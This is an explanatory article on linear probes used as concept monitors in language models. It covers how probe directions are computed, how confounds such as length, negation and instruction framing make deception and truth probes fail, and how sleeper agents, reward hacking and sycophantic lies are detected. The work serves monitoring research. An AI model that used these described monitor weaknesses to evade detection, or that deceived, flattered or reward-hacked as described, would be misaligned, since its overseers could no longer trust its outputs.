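# Linear probes as concept monitors in language models

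## Activations, concept directions and probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier attached to a neural network. It takes numbers that the network has already computed while processing an input, adds them up with fixed weights, and returns a single score for a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense or whether a request is for help with a cyberattack. Researchers first built probes to find out what networks encode. More recently, they have also used them to monitor language models, which are networks that write text by predicting it piece by piece. The monitor raises an alarm when the score for a concept such as deception or danger gets too high. This needs little extra computation because the model computes the numbers anyway, but deciding what a high score means is harder.

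### From a sentence to activations

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sentence "The treasurer hid the missing receipts." might become seven tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers called the token's embedding. At this stage, the list for "hid" is the same as it would be in any other sentence.

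Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which a stack of layers adds to these lists. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the list for "hid" comes to include something about who did the hiding. A feed-forward network then works on each token's list separately. Neither part overwrites what was there before. Each adds its result to the old list, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the update at layer ℓ for one token, which in simplified form is

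h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final token into a score for every possible next token.

An activation is the list h at one token after one layer. Some authors use the word for the output of a single neuron, but in the probing literature it mostly means the whole list. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so our seven tokens would give 224 activations, or a little over 900,000 numbers. A probe typically uses activations from one layer, either at one token or averaged over many.

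The choice of token matters because, in these models, the activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The activation at "treasurer" cannot reflect the hiding, which is mentioned later in the sentence. Researchers often use the last token, here the full stop, because its activation can reflect the whole sentence.

Probes use the whole list of entries in the residual stream because there is no particular reason to expect any single entry to mean something. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the entire space of activations, and the model's weights to match, without changing the model's behaviour. If a concept is represented in the residual stream, it is therefore natural to look for it in a pattern across many entries, called a direction.

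### Directions, scores and thresholds

Three numbers fix an arrow in ordinary space, and 4,096 numbers fix one in a space with more axes. The arithmetic is the same, so three will do. Let the direction for some concept be w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and let one text produce the activation h = (3, 4, 7). The dot product multiplies the lists entry by entry and sums the results:

w·h = 0.6×3 + 0.8×4 + 0×7 = 5.

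A text with the activation (4, −3, 7) gets 2.4 − 2.4 + 0 = 0. The two arrows are equally long and agree in their third entry, yet one reaches five units along the concept direction and the other makes no progress along it at all. That distance is the projection of h onto w. (The dot product equals the projection here because w has length 1. A w twice as long would double every score and leave their order alone.)

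A linear probe adds a constant:

s = w·h + b.

With b = −2, the two texts score 3 and −2. Many probes then convert s to a value between 0 and 1, which looks like a probability and again keeps the order. The weights come from examples with and without the concept, and the simplest method subtracts one group's average activation from the other's. For a text with many tokens, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic linear probe as the average of w·h over all the tokens, plus the constant b.

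Someone has to choose a threshold before acting on a probe's scores. Suppose a probe for deception gives two deceptive texts the scores 3 and 1, and three harmless texts the scores 2, −1 and −2. With a threshold of 0, the probe flags both deceptive texts and one of the harmless ones, so its false positive rate is one in three. Raising the threshold to 2.5 removes the false positive, but the probe then misses the deceptive text that scored 1.

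Most papers report AUROC, which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. In the toy case, the probe correctly orders five of the six pairs of positive and negative examples, so its AUROC is 0.83.

A high AUROC does not determine where to set the threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) set thresholds on concept-free examples so that, with 95% confidence, the false positive rate would stay under a chosen limit. With a 10% limit, the rate on new data was 8.7% in a setting with 372 such examples and 18.7% in one with 100, which was built on the agent benchmark AgentDojo. Chance could explain the higher rate, but a difference between the examples used to set the threshold and the new ones seems more likely. The procedure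 set no threshold in another setting, which had only 23 examples.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Training a probe always returns some vector w, even if the model has no direction for the concept. Most of this work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which is that many of the concepts a network works with correspond to directions in its activation space, and that the projection of an activation onto such a direction measures how strongly the concept is present. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) notes that this would allow both detection and manipulation by simple vector arithmetic. A dot product with the direction measures the concept, and adding the direction to the model's activations strengthens it, which researchers call steering.

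Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, on which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, on which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, since language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the failed case was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify one model, one place in it, one feature and one dataset, and to be judged on that case alone.

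A linear probe may fail because it targets the wrong concept, even when the network has the relevant information. In one example, researchers trained a small network on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for whether the stone was "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99%. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, so the network had the information about colour but represented it linearly only in terms of "mine" and "yours".

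Lee and colleagues also report that relations whose members often appear together in training text, such as country and capital, tend to have linear structure, while rarer pairings, such as company and chief executive, tend not to. The mathematical arguments for linearity cover only the model's last layer, but probes usually work best in the middle layers, so for now the case for a direction in a middle layer has to come from experiment.

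A model presumably handles far more concepts than the 4,096 that could each have a direction perpendicular to all the others. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes the usual proposal, superposition, in which directions are only almost perpendicular, with some interference between them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if each must remain readable by a linear probe. Because of this interference, a text that strongly features a neighbouring concept can slightly change a monitor's score.

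### From word vectors to monitors

The idea that meanings might lie along directions is older than the transformer. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, describes a famous result with word vectors, which assign one fixed list of numbers to each word. Subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the vector for "Woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "Queen". The step from "Man" to "Woman" behaves like a direction for gender. Later results were less favorable. Lee and colleagues cite GloVe, another set of word vectors, which solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

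*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) dates the first probing studies to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. The name and the linear form owe much to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), a study of image networks. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer and compared these probes to thermometers, because they measure the network without changing it. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, a probe on the raw input got 99% of pictures wrong, and the error fell almost continuously to 31% at the deepest layer listed. Deeper layers cannot contain more information about a picture than the picture itself, but they hold it in a form that is easier for a linear classifier to use, which is what a linear probe measures. Alain and Bengio illustrate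 the difference with a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code, which contains all the information in the photograph but would not help a person recognize the lion.

These early probes mostly predicted labels from existing datasets. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let users define a concept by example, and 30 pictures from a search engine could be enough. For "striped", they trained a linear classifier to distinguish the activations of striped pictures from those of random ones. They called the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary a concept activation vector, and calculated how much a small shift in activations along it would raise the network's score for "zebra". Because a random set of pictures also yields a vector, they typically repeated the training 500 times against different random pictures and kept only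 concepts whose effect was consistent.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to chat models and to safety-relevant concepts such as honesty and power-seeking. They extracted directions from the activations on contrasting prompts, usually with 5 to 128 examples, and scored new text by the dot product of its activations with a direction. They made monitoring an explicit aim, and one of their demonstrations marks, token by token, where a model appears to be lying in its answer.

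*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) describes probes as having moved from an analysis tool to a deployment tool. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, report that their findings informed the probes now used in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. Low cost is much of the appeal of probes. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every exchange with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of running the first. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* found that copying out one layer's activations in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model caused no measurable delay for a single input and a 0.067% delay for a batch of eight.

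Training a probe also takes little data, although some concepts need more than others. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) cut the training set from 590 examples to 80. Probes for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies lost a few hundredths of AUROC, while a probe for whether the assistant had followed its instructions lost up to 0.21.

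Using probes for monitoring changes what counts as a good probe. A researcher studying a network is interested in average performance over a dataset, and may learn a lot about a layer from 90% accuracy on a clean test set. An operator has to act on individual scores, for unlabelled texts that may be quite unlike the training examples.

### What a high score might support

Suppose a deception probe gives a high score at the full stop of "The treasurer hid the missing receipts." An observer might conclude that the text contains the concept of deception, that the model represents it, or that the model uses it. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

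A reader can check whether a text contains deception without looking inside the model. The probe's score is good evidence of deception if the probe has been accurate on similar texts and nothing else in the text raised the score. For example, a probe whose deceptive training examples were mostly about money might respond to a mention of receipts rather than to concealment.

To say that a model represents deception is to claim that its activations carry the concept itself, in a form a probe can detect. Accurate classification is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Alain and Bengio tested their probes on a digit-recognition network with random weights, before any training. Probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, even though the network had learned nothing about digits. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) raises the separate possibility that the linear structure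 follows the answers a model is disposed to give, and matches the named concept only where the two coincide.

A model uses the information about deception that a probe finds if the model's output depends on that information. Belinkov stresses that a probe alone cannot show this, since researchers train it separately and the model never uses the probe itself. *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) raises the concern that, in a model that handles images and text, the final step that produces the words might use some other encoding instead of the probe's directions. Only an intervention, such as steering or deleting the direction, can test whether the output depends on it. Belinkov's review cites such experiments, some of which found that it does and others that it does not.

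What a probe needs to detect depends on its use. A filter for cyberattack requests only needs to detect whether the text asks for an attack, and labelled examples will show how often the probe is right. A monitor meant to catch a model deceiving its user needs a probe that tracks something about the model's own conduct, because the model can process a story about a dishonest treasurer without deceiving anyone, and can deceive its user without mentioning dishonesty. Success at spotting deceptive characters in stories is poor evidence that a probe tracks the model's conduct.

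## Choosing the contrasting prompts

A direction computed from texts with and without deception also captures any other difference between the two sets, so in practice the choice of texts determines what the probe measures.

We can think of an activation as a sum of contributions from features of the text, such as its topic, its language, its length and whether anyone in it is deceiving anyone. Subtracting the average negative activation from the average positive one removes every contribution that is equally strong in both sets. This would leave only deception if the sets matched in every other respect, but they rarely do. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual mismatches as length, syntax, vocabulary, answer format and the framing of the task, and warns that the direction may encode these instead of the concept.

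### A confound in numbers

Stories about deception may well be longer than honest ones, because the writer has to explain both what happened and what the victim believes. Suppose an activation has two entries, the first measuring deception and the second measuring text length. If the stories about deception average 1 higher than the honest ones on the first entry and 2 higher on the second, the difference in means is (1, 2).

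Researchers compare two directions using the cosine, which is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their magnitudes. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The difference (1, 2) has magnitude √(1² + 2²) = √5, so its cosine is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 with the concept direction (1, 0) and 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 with the length direction (0, 1). A probe built on this difference therefore mostly detects length.

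The direction, scaled to magnitude 1, is (0.45, 0.89). A short deceptive text, (1, 0), scores 0.45, and a long honest text, (0, 2), scores 1.79. Any threshold low enough to flag the short deceptive text therefore also flags the long honest one.

On the researchers' own data the same probe looks perfect, since a typical positive text (1, 2) scores 2.24 and a typical negative text (0, 0) scores 0. Testing on a held-out part of the data does not expose the problem, because deception and length are correlated there too. More data of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong direction. The solution is to use the same mix of long and short texts in the positive and negative sets, so that length cancels and the difference is (1, 0).

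Matching can also remove things that a reader would count as part of the concept. Wang and colleagues build directions for single words by asking a model to guess a word from clues. For "bank" against "treasury", one prompt lists money, finance, teller and account, and the other lists money, finance, bonds and reserve. Subtraction cancels the clues that fit both words, which removes most of what makes a bank a financial institution and leaves what separates it from a treasury. If they had contrasted "bank" with "clinic", the direction would still have included money. Both directions could be labeled "bank", but a probe built on the treasury contrast would not necessarily score a bank above a clinic.

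So a concept's name does not pick out a direction until someone says what the concept is being compared with.

### Pairs, instructions and answers

The smallest contrast is a single pair of prompts, such as "The treasurer hid the missing receipts" and "The treasurer found the missing receipts". They differ in concealment, but also in whether the receipts turn up, whether the news is good, and everything the model associates with "hid" and "found". In 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced Activation Addition, a steering method that originally used a single pair of prompts. Wang and colleagues describe that single-pair form as sensitive to noise in the prompts.

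Using many pairs reduces the effect of accidental differences. If these point in unrelated directions, their sum over n pairs grows only like √n, while the difference that all the pairs share grows like n. An unintended difference that recurs in every pair, such as bad news always accompanying concealment, also grows like n and remains in the resulting direction. Some researchers therefore fill a fixed sentence template with matched words, so that they know exactly what changes.

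To study a model's own deception rather than deception it reads about, researchers often contrast instructions. They ask the same questions twice, once after telling the model to be honest and once after telling it to deceive, and compare the activations while it answers. However, every activation after the instruction can carry the information that the prompt asked for deception, so a probe may detect that request even if nothing in the answer is deceptive. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) reports this flaw in the training data of several earlier lie detectors. The system prompt, the standing instruction a chat model receives before the user's first message, was enough to predict whether an example was labeled honest or deceptive. In some of the data, it was the only difference between the two.

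Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, automate the instruction contrast for character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The only human input is a description of the trait. In *PERSONA* (2026), which uses a similar pipeline, a language model turns the description into system prompts that encourage or suppress the trait, questions likely to bring it out, and a rubric for scoring the answers. The model under study then answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. In *Persona Matters* (2026), which follows Chen and colleagues' method with 20 questions per trait, a second model scores every answer, and the researchers keep only those that score at least 50 out of 100 for showing the trait and for coherence. The persona vector is the average activation over the tokens of answers given under the encouraging prompts,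 minus the same average for the suppressing prompts.

The scoring step improves on instructions alone because it excludes from the flattery examples any response in which the model ignored the instruction to flatter. The instruction is still in the context, however, so the vector may partly represent being told to flatter rather than flattering.

Automation makes the method easy to repeat. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied it to 240 traits, using five pairs of opposite system prompts and 2,400 answers per side for each trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits and describes both the low and high ends of each. The description of the low end matters for the same reason the choice of "treasury" did. A vector made by contrasting sycophancy with rudeness, rather than with tactful candour, may respond to politeness.

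Small open models seem able to write adequate prompts. *PERSONA* reports that vectors from such prompts still worked, but it measured how well they steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a personality benchmark, not how well they detected a trait in new text. The method also requires that the model being probed can display the trait in coherent prose. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors from successive stages of a model's training, and notes that weaker forms of a trait may exist before the model writes well enough for the method to find them.

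Another way to control for the instruction is to hold it fixed and change only the answer. Von Klinski and colleagues ask a model whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set. As the default assistant, the model answers that the landing was real, and in the role of a conspiracy theorist it answers that the government faked it. They then place both answers after the conspiracy theorist's system prompt. Because the system prompt is now the same for both answers, a probe that scores them differently cannot be relying on it.

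In multiple-choice versions of this design, the two texts may differ in a single letter. An early probe for sleeper agents, which are models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, drew its whole contrast from one question with the answers "yes" and "no". The answers need to be balanced, because if "yes" is always the deceptive answer, the resulting direction partly represents the word "yes". Von Klinski and colleagues therefore aimed for equal numbers of questions with "yes" and "no" as the true answer.

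Changing the answer also has a drawback. In one of the two texts, the researchers have supplied words that the model would not have produced in that context, so the resulting direction may partly reflect how unexpected those words are.

### Opposites and averages

A probe for calm can contrast it with a named opposite, such as anxiety, or with the average of many other emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used the average, using synthetic stories. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) object that most of the other emotions in such a set are negative, so the "calm" direction largely represents pleasant feeling in general. They add that its meaning shifts whenever the set changes.

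A toy calculation shows how large the shift can be. Each emotion has two coordinates, pleasantness and arousal, and calm is at (1, −1). Fear and anger are both at (−1, 1), and sadness and despair are both at (−1, −1), so the average of these four is (−1, 0). Calm minus the average is (2, −1), which has a cosine of 0.89 with pleasantness. If joy and excitement, both at (1, 1), replace sadness and despair while the texts about calm stay the same, the average becomes (0, 1) and calm minus the average becomes (1, −2). This new direction has a cosine of only 0.45 with pleasantness and mainly represents low arousal.

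Using a named opposite keeps the comparison fixed. It also lets the researcher write both texts from one premise, with the same characters and events, whereas independently written stories about a dozen emotions will differ in much besides emotion. But the comparison is narrow, and most of the text a monitor scores contains neither side. A request for a pasta recipe, for example, is neither honest nor deceptive in any interesting sense, so the contrast between honesty and deception does not determine what score it should get, and a threshold halfway between the two sides may be a poor one for recipes. There is therefore a good case for including ordinary text among a monitor's negative examples, or at least among the examples used to set the threshold.

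### Feature Stories

Scherbakov and colleagues have taken the concept-against-opposite design further than anyone else in this literature. Their dataset, Feature Stories, contains 2,072,000 stories covering 1,036 pairs of concepts relevant to AI safety. One pair contrasts genuine goal pursuit with reward hacking, which is earning the reward for a task without doing what the task was for. Humans write only a sentence or two of guidance for each pair. For this pair, the guidance describes one agent that works earnestly toward the objective and another that exploits the reward system for credit.

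A language model writes a setup with a protagonist and constraints, then two stories that develop it, one for each side of the pair. The researchers repeat this for ten setups in each of ten genres, including diaries, news reports and fables, in five languages and with two models, which gives 1,000 stories per side. The corpus cost about $500 to generate, or 48 cents per pair.

They then ran the stories through six models, the base and chat versions of three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. For each story they averaged the activations over all tokens after the first 50, and for each pair they subtracted one side's average from the other's. They also tested whether the format of a story matters, for instance whether the model receives it as bare text, as a user's message or as the assistant's reply. In Qwen3-8B the average cosine between the directions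 from different formats was 0.92 to 0.97. The least stable directions concerned how a reply is presented, such as its verbosity or whether the model mentions its training, while those for emotional and moral contrasts hardly changed.

To test whether the directions depend on a particular kind of story, the researchers left out one language at a time, computed the direction from the other four, and used it to classify the stories in the missing language. Median AUROC across the pairs was 0.997 to 0.999, depending on the model. It was 0.999 to 1.000 when they left out a genre instead, and 0.993 to 0.998 when they computed the direction from one author model's stories and classified the other's. These scores are high, but every test story came from the same pipeline and used the same guidance sentence. If the directions rely on a habit that both author models share when they write about reward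 hacking, none of the three tests would reveal it.

The directions depend more on the data than you would expect from these scores. A direction computed without a given language had a median cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the direction computed from that language alone. The median was about 0.92 for genres and about 0.87 for author models, so the author's style somewhat affects the direction even where it doesn't harm classification.

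The study's most useful finding for anyone planning a probe concerns the number of examples. With only 8 stories per side, median AUROC on held-out stories was already 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model. But two directions computed from independent samples of that size had a median cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, AUROC rose to between 0.985 and 0.997 and the cosine to between 0.91 and 0.93. When the researchers split the full 1,000 stories per side into halves, the two resulting directions agreed at 0.994 to 0.995. (The halves kept each story together with its counterpart and the smaller samples did not, so the last step up may owe something to matching as well as to size.)

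These unstable directions may classify well because each 8-story direction is the stable direction plus its own random error. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so we can treat the errors as perpendicular to the stable direction and to each other. If we do, the cosine between two estimates is the square of each one's cosine with the stable direction, and an agreement of 0.43 means that each has a cosine of about 0.66 with the stable direction. The error adds noise to the scores of both sides but does not systematically favour one.

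Much of the error may also lie in dimensions that have little effect on how a probe ranks texts. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that activations in their data varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Two directions can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions and still rank texts in nearly the same order.

A researcher who only wants to sort texts like the training texts therefore needs only a few dozen examples. Comparing directions between models, or drawing conclusions from what a direction resembles, takes more, because with 8 stories per side a new sample could change the conclusion. A stable direction can still be wrong. In the length example, two halves of a very large dataset would both give a direction very close to (1, 2).

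How quickly a direction settles appears to depend partly on vocabulary, since directions settled more slowly for pairs whose two sides used more similar words. A simple measure of word overlap, computed without any model, had a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.65 with how well independently computed directions agreed. For the median pair, no story mentions its own side's name, so the effect doesn't come from the word "deception" appearing in stories about deception. Some of the concepts that a safety monitor would most need were among the slowest 5% in every model, including truthfulness against lying, loyalty against betrayal, and goal alignment against goal misgeneralization, where a system competently pursues the wrong goal.

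The researchers also looked for the concepts in text that wasn't written to illustrate them, using 128,000 real chatbot conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 128,000 passages from the web. For each side of each pair, they ranked the texts by how strongly their most extreme tokens pointed along the direction, and passed the top 128 to another language model. That model was shown the highest-scoring tokens with a few neighbours and judged whether they clearly expressed the concept. All 1,036 pairs had at least one confirmed example in every model, and more than 1,000 had at least 16 from a single source. Contrasts of style, such as formality against casualness, did best, and specialised ones, such as safe memory access against memory errors, did worst.

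The judge confirmed between 49% and 54% of all candidates. This is good evidence that the directions are related to the concepts they are named for, even outside the synthetic stories. It is weaker evidence that they would make good monitors, because the candidates were the top 0.1% of texts for each concept and about half of them still failed the check. The test also does not measure how many texts with the concept ranked below the top 0.1%. Scherbakov and colleagues caution that a high score may come from a nearby or correlated direction.

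### Truth as the hard case

Truth has turned out to be one of the more difficult concepts to contrast, even though true and false statements are easy to collect, nobody disputes the labels, and the wording can be almost identical, as in "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Canada".

True statements tend to be probable text. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it, and found 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for translations of Spanish words. A probe that separates true from false on such data could be measuring little more than how predictable the statement is.

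Adding the word "not" reverses the relationship between a statement's probability and its truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives France the highest probability of any country, and that completion makes the sentence false. For negated statements, the correlations were −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had shown a few months earlier that negation can make a probe fail. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth detector on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The detector was a small multilayer neural network rather than a linear probe, but its training data posed the same problem. After training on affirmative statements about other topics, it classified 81 to 83% of true and false scientific statements correctly, depending on which LLaMA layer it used. On negated versions, its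 accuracy was 37 to 41%, which is worse than guessing.

Accuracy well below 50% means that the probe detects a real feature but with the wrong sign. Marks and Tegmark suggest that one such feature could be "close association", such as the link between Beijing and China. Using the numbers from the length example, suppose true affirmative statements exceed false ones by 1 along truth and 2 along association, which gives the direction (1, 2). True negated statements have a weaker association than false ones, so the difference between them is (1, −2). The dot product of the two directions is 1 − 4 = −3, so the probe ranks true negated statements below false ones. Combining equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements gives (1, 0), because the association differences cancel.

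Marks and Tegmark found that probes generalized better after training on statements together with their negations or opposites. Adding "x is smaller than y" to "x is larger than y" also helped on quite different datasets, so the benefit didn't come only from seeing the word "not". In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, every kind of probe they trained on this combination was over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations.

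They also tested the likelihood explanation by training probes on nonfactual text that ended in either the most probable or the hundredth most probable next token. Those probes did well on some datasets where truth and probability are correlated, and worse than chance on datasets where they conflict. A truth probe that does well on both kinds must therefore use something besides probability.

Levinstein and Herrmann had tried a similar remedy with less success. They added negated statements about companies to the training data, along with the affirmative versions of all the test facts, and accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60%. They concluded that the original probes had probably not found a representation of truth. But the training data contained only 550 negated statements against some 16,000 affirmative ones, far too few to cancel out the effect of association.

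Later work has mostly confirmed that the negation failure is real and avoidable. *Truth is Universal* (2024) identified two directions that together account for most of the separation between true and false statements, a general one and one that reverses sign under negation. A direction trained on affirmative and negated statements also worked for statements joined by "and" or "or". The paper reports that the resulting classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% on more realistic lies.

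Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, traced the two directions through all 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that it almost always ranked false statements above true ones, but by the middle layers it ranked them correctly. In early layers, the sign-reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction for about 10%. The two were about equal at layer 12, the layer that *Truth is Universal* had analysed, and the general direction accounted for more after that. The two-direction picture therefore seems to describe a stage in the model's processing.

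The choice of layer can't fully explain the reversal, since Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers and still saw it. The model may matter as well. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that success on negation depends more on the language model than on the probe, and tested a series of Llama models of increasing ability. Marks and Tegmark had already seen a hint of this in "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, which separated into true and false along opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model but along the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

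Even the framing of a statement affects the direction a probe finds, and so does its difficulty. Poulis and colleagues presented the same statements with and without the question "Is the following correct?" in front. For simple facts, the two directions were nearly perpendicular in some layers. A probe trained on claims about which of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on harder claims that required counting over five cities. A probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82, so the information was linearly encoded, but along a different direction.

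Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth, including logic, fiction and ethics, in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but they did little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Training on all the kinds together restored high performance throughout, including on sycophantic lies. A broadly shared truth direction therefore exists, but researchers who train only on encyclopedic facts may not find it.

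In another of their datasets, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the model complies by making false statements. A probe trained on this data scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths. It had evidently learned something closer to compliance, which coincides with truth in most honest conversation but with falsehood in this dataset.

von Klinski and colleagues turned this kind of reversal into a systematic test. They built three datasets in which truth conflicts with a suspected confound. For likelihood, a scoring rule and some worked examples make a false answer more probable than the true one. To test for the beliefs of a character, the system prompt gives the model a persona who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 is 13. For compliance, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and the true answer comes in round ones while the false answer follows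 the format.

They evaluated eight linear probes from earlier work, which differed mainly in their training data, and each failed at least one of three tests. They trained their own probe on elementary facts, plus examples in which the answer conflicts with an instruction, and it passed all three. But the same team designed the probe and the tests, so it is unknown whether the probe would resist a confound they did not think of.

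## Computing the direction

A researcher runs the contrasting prompts through the model and keeps one activation per prompt, which gives a positive set and a negative set of points in activation space. The researcher then uses these points to choose the weights w. The common formulas can give quite different weights for the same points, mostly because they treat the variation within each set differently.

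### The difference in means

In symbols, the difference in means is

w = Δμ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the average positive activation and μ⁻ the average negative one. If the texts come in pairs, averaging the paired differences gives the same vector. A natural choice for the constant is b = −w·(μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2, which puts a score of 0 halfway between the two averages.

Suppose a researcher has balanced deceptive and honest texts for length. Length no longer shifts either average, but the texts within each set still vary in length. Let the first entry of an activation rise with both deception and length, and let the second rise with length alone. Honest texts average (0, 0) and deceptive texts average (2, 0), so Δμ = (2, 0). Around these averages, length adds a random amount u to both entries, and unrelated noise adds v to the first. If u and v are independent with variance 1, the first entry has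 variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. In matrix form, this is the within-class covariance

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]].

The averages are 2 apart along Δμ, and the scores in each set have a standard deviation of √2, so the separation is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 standard deviations. If both sets of scores are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with the same standard deviation, AUROC is Φ(separation/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The AUROC here is therefore Φ(1) ≈ 0.84.

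### Subtracting shared noise

The second entry averages 0 in both sets, but it still helps detect deception because it measures length, which is part of the noise in the first entry. Subtracting the second entry from the first cancels u and leaves only v.

A long honest text with activation (2, 2) scores 2 along (1, 0), the same as an average deceptive text at (2, 0). It scores 0 along (1, −1), while the deceptive text still scores 2. The average honest and deceptive scores remain 2 apart, but the standard deviation falls to 1, so the separation rises to 2 standard deviations and AUROC rises to Φ(1.41) ≈ 0.92.

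The Fisher discriminant finds this direction automatically:

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ.

In the example, Σ⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]], and multiplying by (2, 0) gives (2, −2), which points the same way as (1, −1). *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure* (2021) describes an equivalent procedure, which transforms the activations so that their entries are uncorrelated with variance 1 and then uses the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that no other score has a higher AUROC for Gaussian classes with the same covariance.

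The difficulty is estimating Σ. For activations of 4,096 numbers it contains more than 8 million distinct values, and researchers often have only hundreds or thousands of texts. With fewer texts than dimensions, there are directions in which the texts of each class do not vary at all, and the estimated Σ has no inverse. The usual solution is to add a constant λ to its diagonal:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

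where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction near the discriminant if Σ has an inverse, and a very large λ gives the difference in means. In the example, w is proportional to (1 + λ, −1).

| λ | Direction | Separation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| 1 | (2, −1) | 1.79 | 0.90 |
| 4 | (5, −1) | 1.56 | 0.87 |
| very large | (1, 0) | 1.41 | 0.84 |

The table assumes that the researcher knows Σ exactly, which makes λ = 0 the best choice. If Σ is estimated from too few texts, the computed direction approaches, as λ approaches 0, the part of Δμ that lies in directions where the training texts within each class do not vary. In that limit, all positive training texts get the same score and all negative ones get a different score. The training texts are then perfectly separated, but new texts will vary in those directions, so their scores will vary too.

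Sadeghi and Becker tested the whole family on truthfulness and sentiment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. Held-out AUROC peaked at 0.96 to 0.98 near λ = τ and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 for the difference in means. The units matter because τ varied widely between models. It was about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma, so λ = 1 would give practically the difference in means in Llama and almost no regularisation in Gemma.

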